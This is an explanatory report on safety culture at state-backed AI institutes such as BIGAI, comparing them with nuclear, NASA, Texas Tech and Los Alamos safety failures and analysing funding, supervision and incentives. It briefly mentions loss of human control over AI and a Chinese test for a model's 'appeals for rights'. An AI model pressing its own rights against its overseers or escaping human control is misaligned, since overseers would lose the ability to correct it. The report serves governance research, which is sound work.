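# Safety culture in state-backed research institutes pursuing general AI

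## What these institutes are and how safety culture can be observed

A state-backed hybrid institute is a research body that a government founded or mainly funds and that shares staff, money or projects with universities and companies. Examples are the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence in China, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, the Swiss AI Initiative, and the Alan Turing Institute in London. Several such institutes work towards general AI, meaning AI that can handle most intellectual tasks, or build general-purpose models as steps towards it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that the Chinese phrase for general AI can be translated as either "general-purpose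 AI" or the more ambitious "artificial general intelligence".

Advanced AI carries severe risks, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks, or loss of human control over the systems. An institute's safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that shape how seriously it takes those risks when safety conflicts with other goals, such as saving time or money or gaining prestige. Public scrutiny has mostly focused on companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of developers' safety practices, grades nine companies and no state-backed institute.

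### Companies, university departments and testing institutes

A company laboratory answers to owners who want a return on their money, while a hybrid institute answers to a supervising body, which is the ministry, city department or council that approves its leaders, budget or goals. State money alone does not turn a company into a hybrid institute. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes the Chinese developer DeepSeek as now partly state-owned and adds that central and local governments in China want shares in AI start-ups generally. DeepSeek is still a company because private founders set it up and the state took its stake later.

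University departments share academics, and often students, with hybrid institutes. But a department spreads its effort over many small groups, whose professors choose their own topics, and it rarely trains a large model. A hybrid institute can assign a team of engineers and a computing cluster to a single large model.

The purpose of a government AI safety-testing institute is to test other people's models. The United States and the United Kingdom set up the first ones in late 2023 (the British one is now called the AI Security Institute). *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes their core work as technical research, standard-setting and cooperation, with most emphasis on testing whether models have dangerous abilities. The survey looked for Chinese bodies that do similar work, and two of the five it found most promising were state-backed laboratories that also develop AI. Hybrid institutes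 like these can easily end up as both the tester and the developer being tested.

### Funding, supervision, metrics and mixed staff

Four features of these institutes could plausibly affect their attention to safety.

How long funding lasts matters as much as who provides it. A five-year grant that covers general costs lets an institute keep people whose work produces neither papers nor products, as is true of much safety testing. Project grants come with promised outputs, so tests that no funder requested have no budget. Companies fund institutes as customers who want a working model. None of these effects is certain, and a long grant can also sustain an institute that never tests anything.

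The supervising body can demand safety work, ignore it or displace it with other demands. Governments often have conflicting interests, since the department that wants a national model soon may also be the one that would have to ask for a delay. Nuclear power has a long history with this conflict. *Safety Culture* (1991), a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), says governments should minimize conflicts of interest in safety matters and protect safety questions from pressure by bodies with less direct responsibility for them.

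A performance metric is a measured result that others use to judge an institute or its staff, such as papers, benchmark scores, spin-off firms or deadlines met. People tend to work towards whatever earns them money and promotion. For power stations, the IAEA report recommends that incentives depend on safety performance as well as output. An equivalent metric at an AI institute would credit a team for finding a flaw that postpones a release.

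Academic and industrial work mix when a professor spends two days a week at the institute, when a company lends engineers or computing power, or when a firm uses a joint project's model in its product. These arrangements can spread good habits, but they can also create confusion about who is responsible for the model. The IAEA recommends clear reporting lines, "few and simple interfaces" between organisations, and reviews to make sure that shared responsibilities leave no gaps. A model with authors at a university, an institute and a company has many interfaces, and each partner may assume that another one did the testing.

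### China's new-type R&D institutions

China has a legal and policy category for such bodies, *xinxing yanfa jigou* (新型研发机构), translated as new-type, new-style or new R&D institutions. According to *Guangdong's New R&D Institutes*, national policy built on local experience, with Guangdong province as a front runner, and aimed to bridge the gap between research and application. The *Profile* of the Shanghai AI Laboratory by MERICS, a German research institute on China, counts the laboratory as one of these institutions.

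China's Ministry of Science and Technology set the national rules in its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* (2019). An institution must be an independent legal person. It can register as a non-profit "private non-enterprise unit", an enterprise, or a public institution, which is a body that government departments create and lead but whose employees are not civil servants. Non-profits may not pay dividends to their funders. The ministry encourages enterprises to reinvest their profits in research but does not require it.

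Income can come from the funders' investment, technology development and transfer, government purchases of services, and research grants. Local governments may add buildings, equipment and running costs. The ministry wants "relatively stable" income but sets no term, so how long the money lasts depends on whoever is paying. The founder is responsible for the institution and can dissolve it.

The rules leave managers a lot of freedom over staff. They recruit on the open market, set salaries at market rates and tie income to innovation and performance. Researchers who help turn a discovery into a product can receive shares, stock options or part of a project's income. University staff can work at the institution part-time under a contract. The document's translators at Georgetown University explain that older state laboratories had trouble turning breakthroughs into products, and these incentives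 are meant to fix that.

In principle, a board of funders, sector experts and the institution's own representatives selects the head and reviews budgets and pay. The institution also sets up an advisory committee that covers research integrity and ethics, among other subjects, and a Communist Party organisation to ensure the Party's leadership.

Local governments evaluate the institutes' performance and adjust their support to the results, and the ministry conducts its own follow-up evaluations. Indicators should stress the quality of innovation and its contribution, and take users' opinions into account. None of the eighteen articles mentions safety, but three mention research ethics, and breaches of research ethics carry legal consequences. A supervising body that wanted to assess safety could therefore do so under the research ethics provisions. Cities and provinces can also write their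 own policies, and some may require more.

When a city or province funds an institute, the priorities of its local leaders matter. In his part of the notes he wrote with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society reports that regional leaders are assessed on four metrics: job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output, and social stability. He says every local choice on AI policy can be traced to these priorities. He cites no document for the list, and it applies to politicians, not laboratories. If the priorities do influence the institutes, a mayor gains when an institute produces spin-off firms and high-profile models, but gains nothing measurable when it holds a model back for another month of tests. Social stability is a partial exception, because it gives officials a reason to care what a model writes about politics, though a much weaker reason to ask whether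 the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Safety culture and how to measure it

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the IAEA, introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986 in its summary of the meeting that reviewed the Chernobyl accident. The term spread before people agreed on its meaning, so in 1991 the group published a definition in the report already mentioned, known as INSAG-4. It defined safety culture as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues have "overriding priority" and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, refers to protection and safety in general rather than to nuclear plants.

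INSAG-4 divides safety culture into two parts: the framework that managers set up (policies, resources, reporting lines) and the way staff respond to it. Attitudes are hard to see, so the IAEA group proposed to judge them by their visible effects. It expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of well over a hundred pointed questions. Examples include whether anyone can name a promotion that depended on a person's attitude to safety, how often production interrupts scheduled training, and whether junior staff can take a concern straight to the plant manager and know that they can.

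Eight of the questions are for research organisations. They cover whether researchers know how others will use their results, whether they report misuse, and where they can appeal if a first warning has no effect. All eight are written for a laboratory that supplies findings to a power station run by someone else. An AI institute that trains and releases its own model is both laboratory and operator, so the questions for operators apply to it too.

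To answer such questions, an assessor needs access. The IAEA's *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) combines document reviews, questionnaires, interviews, observation and focus groups. Inspectors from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also hold focus groups, watch selected work, and read the root-cause investigations of the failures that prompted the inspection. Incident records help too, but they must be read carefully. INSAG-4 warns against punishing errors so harshly that people hide them, and a plant may have few reported mistakes because its staff are afraid to report them.

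Writers on AI governance have taken up the idea of safety culture, as *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) documents. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggests that developers of high-risk AI could be required to show evidence of their safety culture, or to score well enough in an independent assessment of it. No public assessment or staff survey of this sort seems to exist in English for any state-backed hybrid AI institute, though there may be an internal one, or one in Chinese or Arabic.

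There is little material even on companies. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report for the US government that found significant safety concerns among workers at leading AI companies. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, has since run an anonymous survey on what stops people from speaking up, but only for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. *The AI Whistleblower Initiative* (The Cognitive Revolution) summarises AIWI's earlier research, which found that most company insiders did not know whether their employer had an internal whistleblowing policy. Nobody seems to have asked the staff of a state-backed institute the same question.

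### Six signs visible from outside

An outsider without access to staff has to rely on what an institute publishes and does in public, which reveals parts of the framework but very little about attitudes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a component that an organisation can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. The signs below are evidence about a culture, but an institute could show several of them and still be careless.

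1. A safety framework with thresholds. A safety framework is a published document that sets out which risks a developer tests for, which results are unacceptable and what the developer then does. Without thresholds it commits nobody to much. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best reached 34% and the median was 18%, so companies have not set a high bar.

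2. Safety results in the institute's own model reports. Developers usually publish a report with a new model. The thing to look for is tests for severe risks on that particular model, with methods and numbers. A safety benchmark that the institute wrote for the whole field does not count.

3. A named person or board able to stop a release. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving decisions to train or deploy models, whereas eight of the twelve companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, by Stelling and colleagues' count. The power has to be real. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

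4. Staff or budget for safety. The useful figure is how many people work on the risks of the institute's own models. INSAG-4 also asks about the standing of the senior safety manager next to the heads of other functions, which an organisation chart sometimes shows.

5. Channels for raising concerns. A good policy names a route around the line manager and protects people who use it. OpenAI has published such a policy, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. At a hybrid institute it also matters whether a visiting professor or a partner company's engineer may use the channel.

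6. Independent checks. These include outside tests before release and audits of the organisation, the subject of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The Future of Life Institute asks companies what financial and governance ties they have with their outside evaluators. The same question matters for a state-backed institute, because a state testing centre under the same supervising body is hardly an outsider.

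A developer's documents can make its safety practices look better than they are. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where such results usually appear. An institute may also test carefully and publish nothing, so its practices can look worse than they are. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. Where there is no public evidence on a sign of safety culture, the right entry is "unknown".

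### Safety research and safety practice

Some research institutes publish many papers on safety. Safety research is published work on making AI safe, whether it concerns an institute's own models or someone else's. Safety practice is how an institute addresses the risks of its own models through tests, limits, release decisions and the handling of incidents.

An institute can be a leader in safety research and still show almost no evidence of safety practice when it releases its own models. Imagine an institute that publishes forty safety papers in a year, including a benchmark that laboratories around the world adopt. In June it releases a large model with open weights, so anyone can run or alter the model and the institute can never recall it. The ministry wanted the model ready for a national conference. The model's report gives scores for mathematics and coding, but it mentions no test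 for help with weapons or cyberattacks and names nobody who could have delayed the release.

This can happen without anyone there being cynical, because the usual metrics give credit for papers but none for a late model. Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisational culture quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, advised observers to look for conflicts between an organisation's declared values and its behaviour, and then to find out what drives the behaviour.

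### What anquan covers

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. According to the China scholar Matt Sheehan, cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the word has historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over AI when the Communist Party speaks of keeping AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Contacts close to Chinese regulators gave Graylin and colleagues a similar account in 2026, describing the working definition of safety as security and information control. Misuse for weapons received comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions had begun to take it up.

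Some Chinese test suites combine checks for politically or socially unacceptable content with checks for security risks. One of the Beijing institutes runs FlagEval, a platform with a category called "Safety and values". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, this category covers both content "harmful to the national image" and content that could be used in a cyberattack. A think tank under China's industry ministry tests models for gender bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". It also tests for "appeals for rights" by the model, which may reflect a worry about loss of control.

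This makes it easy to overestimate or underestimate a Chinese institute's attention to severe risks. Its "safety team" could consist largely of people who screen political content, and a high "safety" score could mean that the model avoids forbidden topics. But work labelled *anquan* can also address severe risks. A Chinese standards committee's 2024 framework on AI risks uses the same word and covers biological and chemical weapons and loss of human control. To compare such an institute with one in Zurich or London, a reader has to check the individual test questions, because a score is evidence about severe risks only if its questions concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

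## What research on space agencies and public laboratories found about safety

Some people who want governments to build advanced AI argue that a public laboratory would be safer than a company because it need not make a profit. A company earns nothing from a model it holds back, so its managers have a reason to cut testing short, while a public laboratory's managers can in principle wait. The Centre for Future Generations applies this argument to safety research in *CERN for AI*, its proposal for a large European laboratory. The Centre calls making frontier AI safe an unsolved scientific problem, and says the EU cannot gamble on "foreign, profit-driven companies" to solve it or rely on regulation alone.

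The label "CERN for AI" comes from the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund jointly, and people use it for very different plans. A reply posted under *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which its author wrote with the AI model Claude, cites a count by the Simon Institute of 14 proposals and three existing projects. Some would be a public counterweight to companies, while others would test models, secure computing power for Europe, or build frontier models.

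Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, defines a CERN for AI as a civilian project that pools the resources of many countries and companies so that the technology is secure, safe and in the global interest. He leaves open the project's basic goals, its members and whether it would be a government agency or a non-profit. Safety is the purpose of the project under his definition, but he describes no mechanism for keeping it first when a deadline approaches. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects a CERN-like organisation for AI safety research to need staff to manage its relationships with commercial laboratories.

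Public ownership removes the pressure to make a profit, but that improves safety only if no other pressure replaces it, such as a minister's deadline or a threat to next year's budget. NASA, the American space agency, is a good test of whether removing the profit motive is enough, because it has no shareholders and it lost two space shuttles with everyone on board.

### The Challenger launch decision

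Each space shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, built in segments, with rubber O-rings to seal the joints. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but after some early flights engineers found that hot gas had eroded them. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. From then on they treated erosion as expected, and every safe landing seemed to confirm that the joint had a safety margin.

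In January 1985 a shuttle stood on the launch pad through three nights of unprecedented cold. After the flight, engineers found that gas had eroded the primary sealing ring in one booster joint and reached the backup ring, so the joint had nearly failed. They realised they needed data on how cold affects the rings, but nobody hurried to collect it because the backup ring was undamaged and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida. NASA had put the joint in its most serious hazard category, then moved it to a lower one on the grounds that the second ring was a backup. The agency closed the problem in its tracking system in the month before the Challenger accident.

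On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, recommended delaying Challenger's launch the next morning because the forecast was colder than anything in their experience. Thirty-four people in Utah, Alabama and Florida discussed the recommendation by telephone from 8:45 to 11:15 p.m. Eastern time, still without test data on cold and erosion. NASA managers challenged it, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and the group accepted the risk. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

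The Rogers Commission, a presidential inquiry, found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe. Nobody could have proved either without data on launches in such cold, so NASA's choice of which proof to require determined whether the launch went ahead.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people gradually accept as normal something that should not happen under their own design. She argued that managers mostly followed NASA's rules, and that years of small, reasonable-looking decisions had made the danger seem ordinary. In the popular account, by contrast, managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

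Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared the flights to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the comparison made sense only in hindsight, because a person playing roulette knows that the next shot may kill, and NASA's staff did not see their decisions that way. If managers knowingly gambled, NASA could help prevent another accident by replacing them with more careful people. But if Vaughan is right, careful people in the same positions would probably have made the same decision, and NASA needed someone outside the group who could make the group look at the whole record.

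### Columbia: a shrinking budget and a fixed date

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office that had direct authority across NASA and was independent of the programmes it checked. NASA created an office at headquarters in July 1986 but did not give it that authority, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. In 1990 congressional auditors concluded that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation. On 1 February 2003 a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up while returning to Earth, again killing all seven people on board.

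The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's organisation as much weight among the causes as the piece of insulating foam that damaged the wing. It began with money. The shuttle programme lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, while NASA as a whole lost 13%. One reason was a 1994 White House decision that human space flight had to cover any cost overruns on the International Space Station, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that part of the budget. The workforce shrank too:

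| People working on the shuttle | 1993 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 30,091 | 17,462 |
| NASA employees | 3,781 | 1,718 |
| NASA employees at headquarters | 120 | 12 |
| Contractors' employees | 26,310 | 15,744 |

A 1994 review by the National Academy of Public Administration attributed the early cuts mainly to greater efficiency. In 1996 NASA's outside safety panel found that the reforms had not created unacceptable risks. But by 1999 another review team was warning that the wish to save money was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk.

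NASA then set a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching a space station module called Node 2. The station was late and over budget, and the agency had to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. According to the board, the date was realistic when managers set it in 2001, but delays used up the slack and NASA kept the date, until it needed ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the day. The number of spare days left in the schedule became one of the main measures of both programmes, and it took up more than half the slides in some monthly briefings to the head of NASA. Senior managers told investigators that there was no undue pressure, but the workforce said there was, and the board agreed with the workforce.

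Foam from the external fuel tank kept hitting the shuttle. The design also forbade this, but NASA came to treat it as a maintenance matter because each shuttle had landed safely. In October 2002 a large piece of foam came off and damaged a booster. For the first time, managers did not classify such a loss as an in-flight anomaly. They set the deadline for finding the cause after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's launch. The safety office at headquarters supplied an estimate that the same foam had a 99% chance of staying in place. The board found that pieces from that area had come off on about 10% of flights.

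### Safety staff who depended on the programme

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, and foam struck its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers focused on who wanted the pictures and whether the requests had come through the proper channels, and no pictures were taken. The engineers then had to show without them that the wing was in danger. They used a computer model to estimate the damage, though the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was built for. The senior managers' team, which was supposed to meet daily, met five times in 16 days.

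During Columbia's last flight, safety staff attended meetings but hardly spoke. When someone asked the most senior safety representative at headquarters about getting pictures of the shuttle in orbit, he deferred to the programme's managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributed this to how safety work was organised, not to timidity. The shuttle programme bought safety services from the space centres, so it paid the people who were meant to challenge it. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center in Houston held safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to assess his own work independently. The programme's manager, who was responsible for overall safety, had only one person on his safety staff.

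NASA later concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, which was already in preparation, might have reached the crew in time if managers had known by the seventh day that the damage was catastrophic. The board called such a rescue challenging but feasible.

The board's main remedy was an independent technical authority with its own engineers, money from headquarters and no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and check that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only this authority would be able to grant waivers, which allow a shuttle to fly despite breaking a requirement. NASA had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of them had gone unreviewed for ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, in Warwick's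 report on the findings.

This evidence is limited because the board looked for causes after a disaster, and agencies that never had an accident might have had the same budget cuts and deadlines. NASA also relied on companies that worked for profit. Thiokol was one, and in 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of two aerospace firms that kept 35% of any savings it made. Someone who favours public laboratories could blame NASA's failure on this profit motive, but the pressures on the budget and schedule would have existed without contractors. The Node 2 date came from NASA's need to please its political funders, and the White House and NASA's own leaders decided to take money from the shuttle.

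### The explosion at Texas Tech

Texas Tech University, a state university, joined a research programme on explosives in October 2008. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the programme through Northeastern University, which subcontracted part of it to Texas Tech. On 7 January 2010 a graduate student was stirring an explosive compound when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reconstructs the accident.

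The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but only by word of mouth, and none of the students the investigators interviewed understood it to be strict. The injured student and a first-year colleague wanted enough material from one batch for all their tests, so they made about ten grams, a hundred times the limit. They did not ask the professors, and no laboratory, department or university rule required them to. They had noticed that small amounts did not explode when wet and assumed that larger amounts would not either.

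The funder's agreements required committees to approve research protocols in advance for work with human subjects, laboratory animals or recombinant DNA, but not for work with explosives. A general clause made the university responsible for the researchers' safety. So the funder knew how to attach conditions to a grant, and federal law already required it to do so for other risks.

The university had a safety plan based on a federal laboratory standard. The plan was voluntary, because federal workplace safety law did not cover state employees and Texas had no equivalent law. It dealt with poisons and other health hazards and barely mentioned explosions. Safety inspectors often found violations, but they could not close a laboratory, and their office reported to the vice president for finance. The head of the chemistry department, who was supposed to act on their reports, also ran their own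 research. Some professors thought the inspectors were "building a case" against them. There had also been an earlier warning, when another student in the same research groups made 30 grams of an explosive by mistake. Nobody reported it outside the groups.

After the accident, the universities in the programme voluntarily stopped this work, for about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten elsewhere. The funder brought in outside experts to review written procedures. The experts recommended a limit of 500 milligrams, but the Texas Tech professors chose 50. In 2011 the funder required a research safety plan from all the university centres it paid for. Texas Tech moved its safety office under the vice president for research, who controlled internal research money.

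Outside attention also seems to have kept Texas Tech making changes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board announced its findings on the university's 2010 laboratory accident on 19 October 2011 (*CSB Releases Investigation into 2010 Texas Tech Laboratory Accident*, 2011). Nine days later, according to Texas Tech University's *TTU's Ongoing Response*, the university announced a university-wide laboratory safety committee. The dates alone cannot prove that the findings led to the committee.

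The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called the original grant a missed opportunity to influence safety. Its case study shows that a funder can change a laboratory's rules within months, but gives no figures on whether accidents became rarer. For an AI institute, the obvious equivalent is a grant that requires tests for severe risks before a model is released, which would be much stronger than a clause that makes safety the recipient's responsibility.

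### Los Alamos

The US government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, but in 2006 a for-profit consortium, including the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, began running it under contract. Plutonium can start a nuclear chain reaction if workers put too much of it close together. Criticality safety specialists set limits to prevent this.

According to *Nuclear Negligence* (2017), a series by the Center for Public Integrity, technicians at Los Alamos National Laboratory's plutonium facility broke limits meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction in August 2011, when they lined up eight plutonium rods to photograph them. Most of the criticality specialists left around the time of the incident, frustrated with how managers treated the risk. In 2013 the laboratory's director halted work in the facility, and parts of it stayed shut for nearly four years.

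The Energy Department set the consortium's fee each year after an evaluation in which safety was one item alongside weapons work. The reporters argued that penalties for safety failures were too light to change much. The lack of safety staff eventually also stopped much of the weapons work.

### Why people neglect work that nobody measures

NASA could count the spare days in its schedule exactly, but it had no comparable number for the danger from foam. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why this sort of imbalance matters in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model an employee divides effort between two tasks. The employer cannot see the effort itself, so it pays a salary plus a bonus that depends on measured results. Suppose the first task is capability work, which benchmark scores measure fairly well, and the second is safety work, which has no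 usable measure. The best bonus rate for capability work is then:

b₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ₁² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² / C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more capability work, and B₂ is the value of a little more safety work. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly capability work and safety work, respectively, become more tiring as the employee does more of them. C₁₂ describes how much capability work adds to the burden of safety work, r is the employee's dislike of risk, and σ₁² is the amount of noise in the capability measure.

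In the numerator, which matters most, C₁₂ / C₂₂ is the amount of safety work the employee drops for each extra unit of capability work, so the employer subtracts the value of that lost work from the gain. If each hour of capability work displaces an hour of safety work and both are worth the same, the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure capability work perfectly. The denominator lowers the bonus further when the measure is noisy, because employees want extra pay for accepting an income that depends on luck.

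For example, a researcher might split a 40-hour week between safety and capability work and enjoy both. The first hour of each is worth $20 to them in satisfaction, and each further hour of the same work is worth 50 cents less than the one before. With no bonus, they split the week evenly. Each dollar of bonus per capability hour moves one hour from safety to capability work, so at $20 they do no safety work.

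In the next case, the institute rewards safety work too. Because safety work is hard to see, we assume that only a quarter of the hours spent on it leave a trace that managers can count, such as a written test result.

| Bonus per capability hour | Bonus per visible safety hour | Share of safety hours visible | Capability hours | Safety hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | any | 20 | 20 |
| $10 | $0 | any | 30 | 10 |
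| $20 | $0 | any | 40 | 0 |
| $20 | $40 | one quarter | 30 | 10 |
| $20 | $80 | one quarter | 20 | 20 |
| $20 | $40 | half | 20 | 20 |

The institute can restore the safety hours by lowering the capability bonus, paying much more for visible safety work, or getting better at detecting safety work. Paying more has drawbacks. If chance decides which hours managers see, a researcher who does 20 safety hours gets $400 on average at the $80 rate, but might get $160 one week and $640 the next. If the researcher can choose which hours managers see, they will choose the kind of safety work that managers count.

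Holmström and Milgrom also considered dividing jobs so that one person does the measurable work for a strong bonus and another does the rest on a fixed salary. The Columbia investigators wanted an independent technical authority, which is close to this arrangement because its engineers would have had no stake in the schedule.

Another option is to require staff to meet a minimum standard before they get any bonus. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA's 1996 contract with United Space Alliance required the company to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees. Such gates catch only the problems they check for, and Columbia still flew with an unsolved foam problem.

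The model leaves out a lot. The "bonus" can stand for promotion or prestige, which matter more than cash to many researchers, but people also do careful work out of professional pride, and a few may do it whatever the reward. The researcher in the example values safety work for its own sake, but still stops doing it entirely when the bonus for something else is large enough. No one knows how large that bonus has to be in a real laboratory.

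### Public organisations that stay safe

Public bodies can also do dangerous work for decades with very few disasters. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study how they do this, and called them high-reliability organisations. The group observed flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, federal air traffic control and a company-owned nuclear power station. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the results in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991).

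On an aircraft carrier, crews land planes on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. In quiet periods the organisation runs by rank and written procedure. When the pace rises, whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In a busy control room, air traffic controllers gather behind a colleague who is under strain and watch for trouble without being told to. Staff train constantly and learn to report their own mistakes.

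The leaders of these organisations treated a serious accident as unacceptable and paid for spare staff and equipment. Passengers, regulators and other outsiders watched closely. The organisations did the same kind of work every day, so crews could practise and learn from small errors. Stopping was also a normal part of the job, and a controller who kept an aircraft waiting had done nothing wrong. Public ownership does not seem to explain their safety, since one of the original cases was a company's power station.

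The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked for the same qualities in organisations closer to NASA. The office that runs the US Navy's nuclear reactors had operated them for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its leaders ask for dissenting opinions when nobody offers any. The Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the Thresher in 1963, was relatively immune to budget pressure, and managers could not waive its requirements on their own authority.

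The board's third example, the Aerospace Corporation, is more like a state-backed institute. It is a federally funded research centre that checks rockets for the US Air Force and has no stake in their cost or schedule. Launches in its programme failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The comparison is rough because the Air Force and commercial customers may have used different rockets and spent different amounts on each launch.

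The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any organisation could consistently prevent serious accidents if its technology was complicated enough. In his theory of "normal accidents", parts of such systems interact in ways that nobody foresees, and extra safety layers can add new interactions. The Columbia investigators drew on both this theory and high reliability theory, which holds that well-run organisations can prevent such accidents. They wanted NASA to believe that it could prevent serious accidents, and to be wary of adding protective layers for their own sake.

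### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The space shuttle's written design requirements forbade foam strikes and O-ring erosion, so investigators could see exactly when NASA's engineers began to tolerate them. Many AI developers have never stated which test results would be unacceptable. If an institute has not set such thresholds, outside observers have no standard for judging whether it has begun to tolerate more risk.

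The harm also differs. Columbia's crew and the Texas Tech student were close to the hazard, and the accidents were obvious. If someone uses a model with open weights to prepare a cyberattack, the victims may be in another country and the model's role may never be discovered. NASA could ground its remaining shuttles, whereas a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. High-reliability organisations learn from thousands of similar operations, but an AI institute might release only one large model a year, with abilities that the previous one lacked.

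All the cases in this section are American, and most became known because of an accident. A ministry in Beijing or Abu Dhabi may put pressure on an institute in other ways, or respond to problems that never reach the public. The cases are more useful for identifying what to look for in an AI institute than for predicting how often it will fail.

### What to expect of state-backed AI institutes

The Texas Tech grant suggests that institutes will test for severe risks mainly where a funder requires the tests or pays for them separately. If so, institutes whose grant terms name such tests should be more likely to include results in their model reports, and general clauses about responsible research should make little difference. An institute that publishes thorough tests without a funder asking for them would be evidence against this.

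NASA's experience suggests that safety staff should rarely delay a release when the body supervising them sets the release date and also controls their pay or careers. Evidence that safety staff can delay a release would be a named person with independent funding who can block it, and at least one model that came out late or in a restricted form because of a test. Such a delay would be surprising at an institute whose safety staff depend entirely on the team building the model.

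Performance metrics should affect which kind of safety work an institute does. If its targets count papers, benchmark scores and spin-off firms, the multitask model predicts that it will publish plenty of safety research but run few tests on its own AI systems. If it tests them in detail anyway, that would suggest that professional pride or some less visible reward is stronger than the multitask model assumes.

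When academic and industrial partners build a model together, probably none of them will take full responsibility for testing it, just as neither a federal department nor the two universities it worked with took full responsibility for explosives. A joint model should therefore come with fewer safety results than a single developer's model, unless the partners have agreed in writing who does the tests. A full set of results from a joint project without such an agreement would be evidence against this.

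## Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) opened in 2020 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that equals or exceeds people at most mental tasks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, studied the institute a few years later. According to CSET's *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, BIGAI is the only Chinese AI laboratory that openly makes AGI its sole mission.

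BIGAI's best-known system is Tongtong, a simulated little girl who, according to the institute, has the intelligence of a five- or six-year-old. Such a system is unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, so the safety questions are mostly about what BIGAI wants to build next and whether it is forming safety habits that would still work if it succeeded.

### Backers, staff and companies

Beijing's city government guided BIGAI's founding, and its science and technology commission supported the institute's approval as a non-profit new-type R&D institution. The national ministries for science and education also back it. BIGAI's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General AI", 2026) lists these backers but gives no budget, and neither does CSET's summary, so it is unclear how much each body pays and how long the money lasts. CSET reports that the premises have room for 1,000 staff and that BIGAI has recruited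 about 30 top scientists who trained at leading American and British universities.

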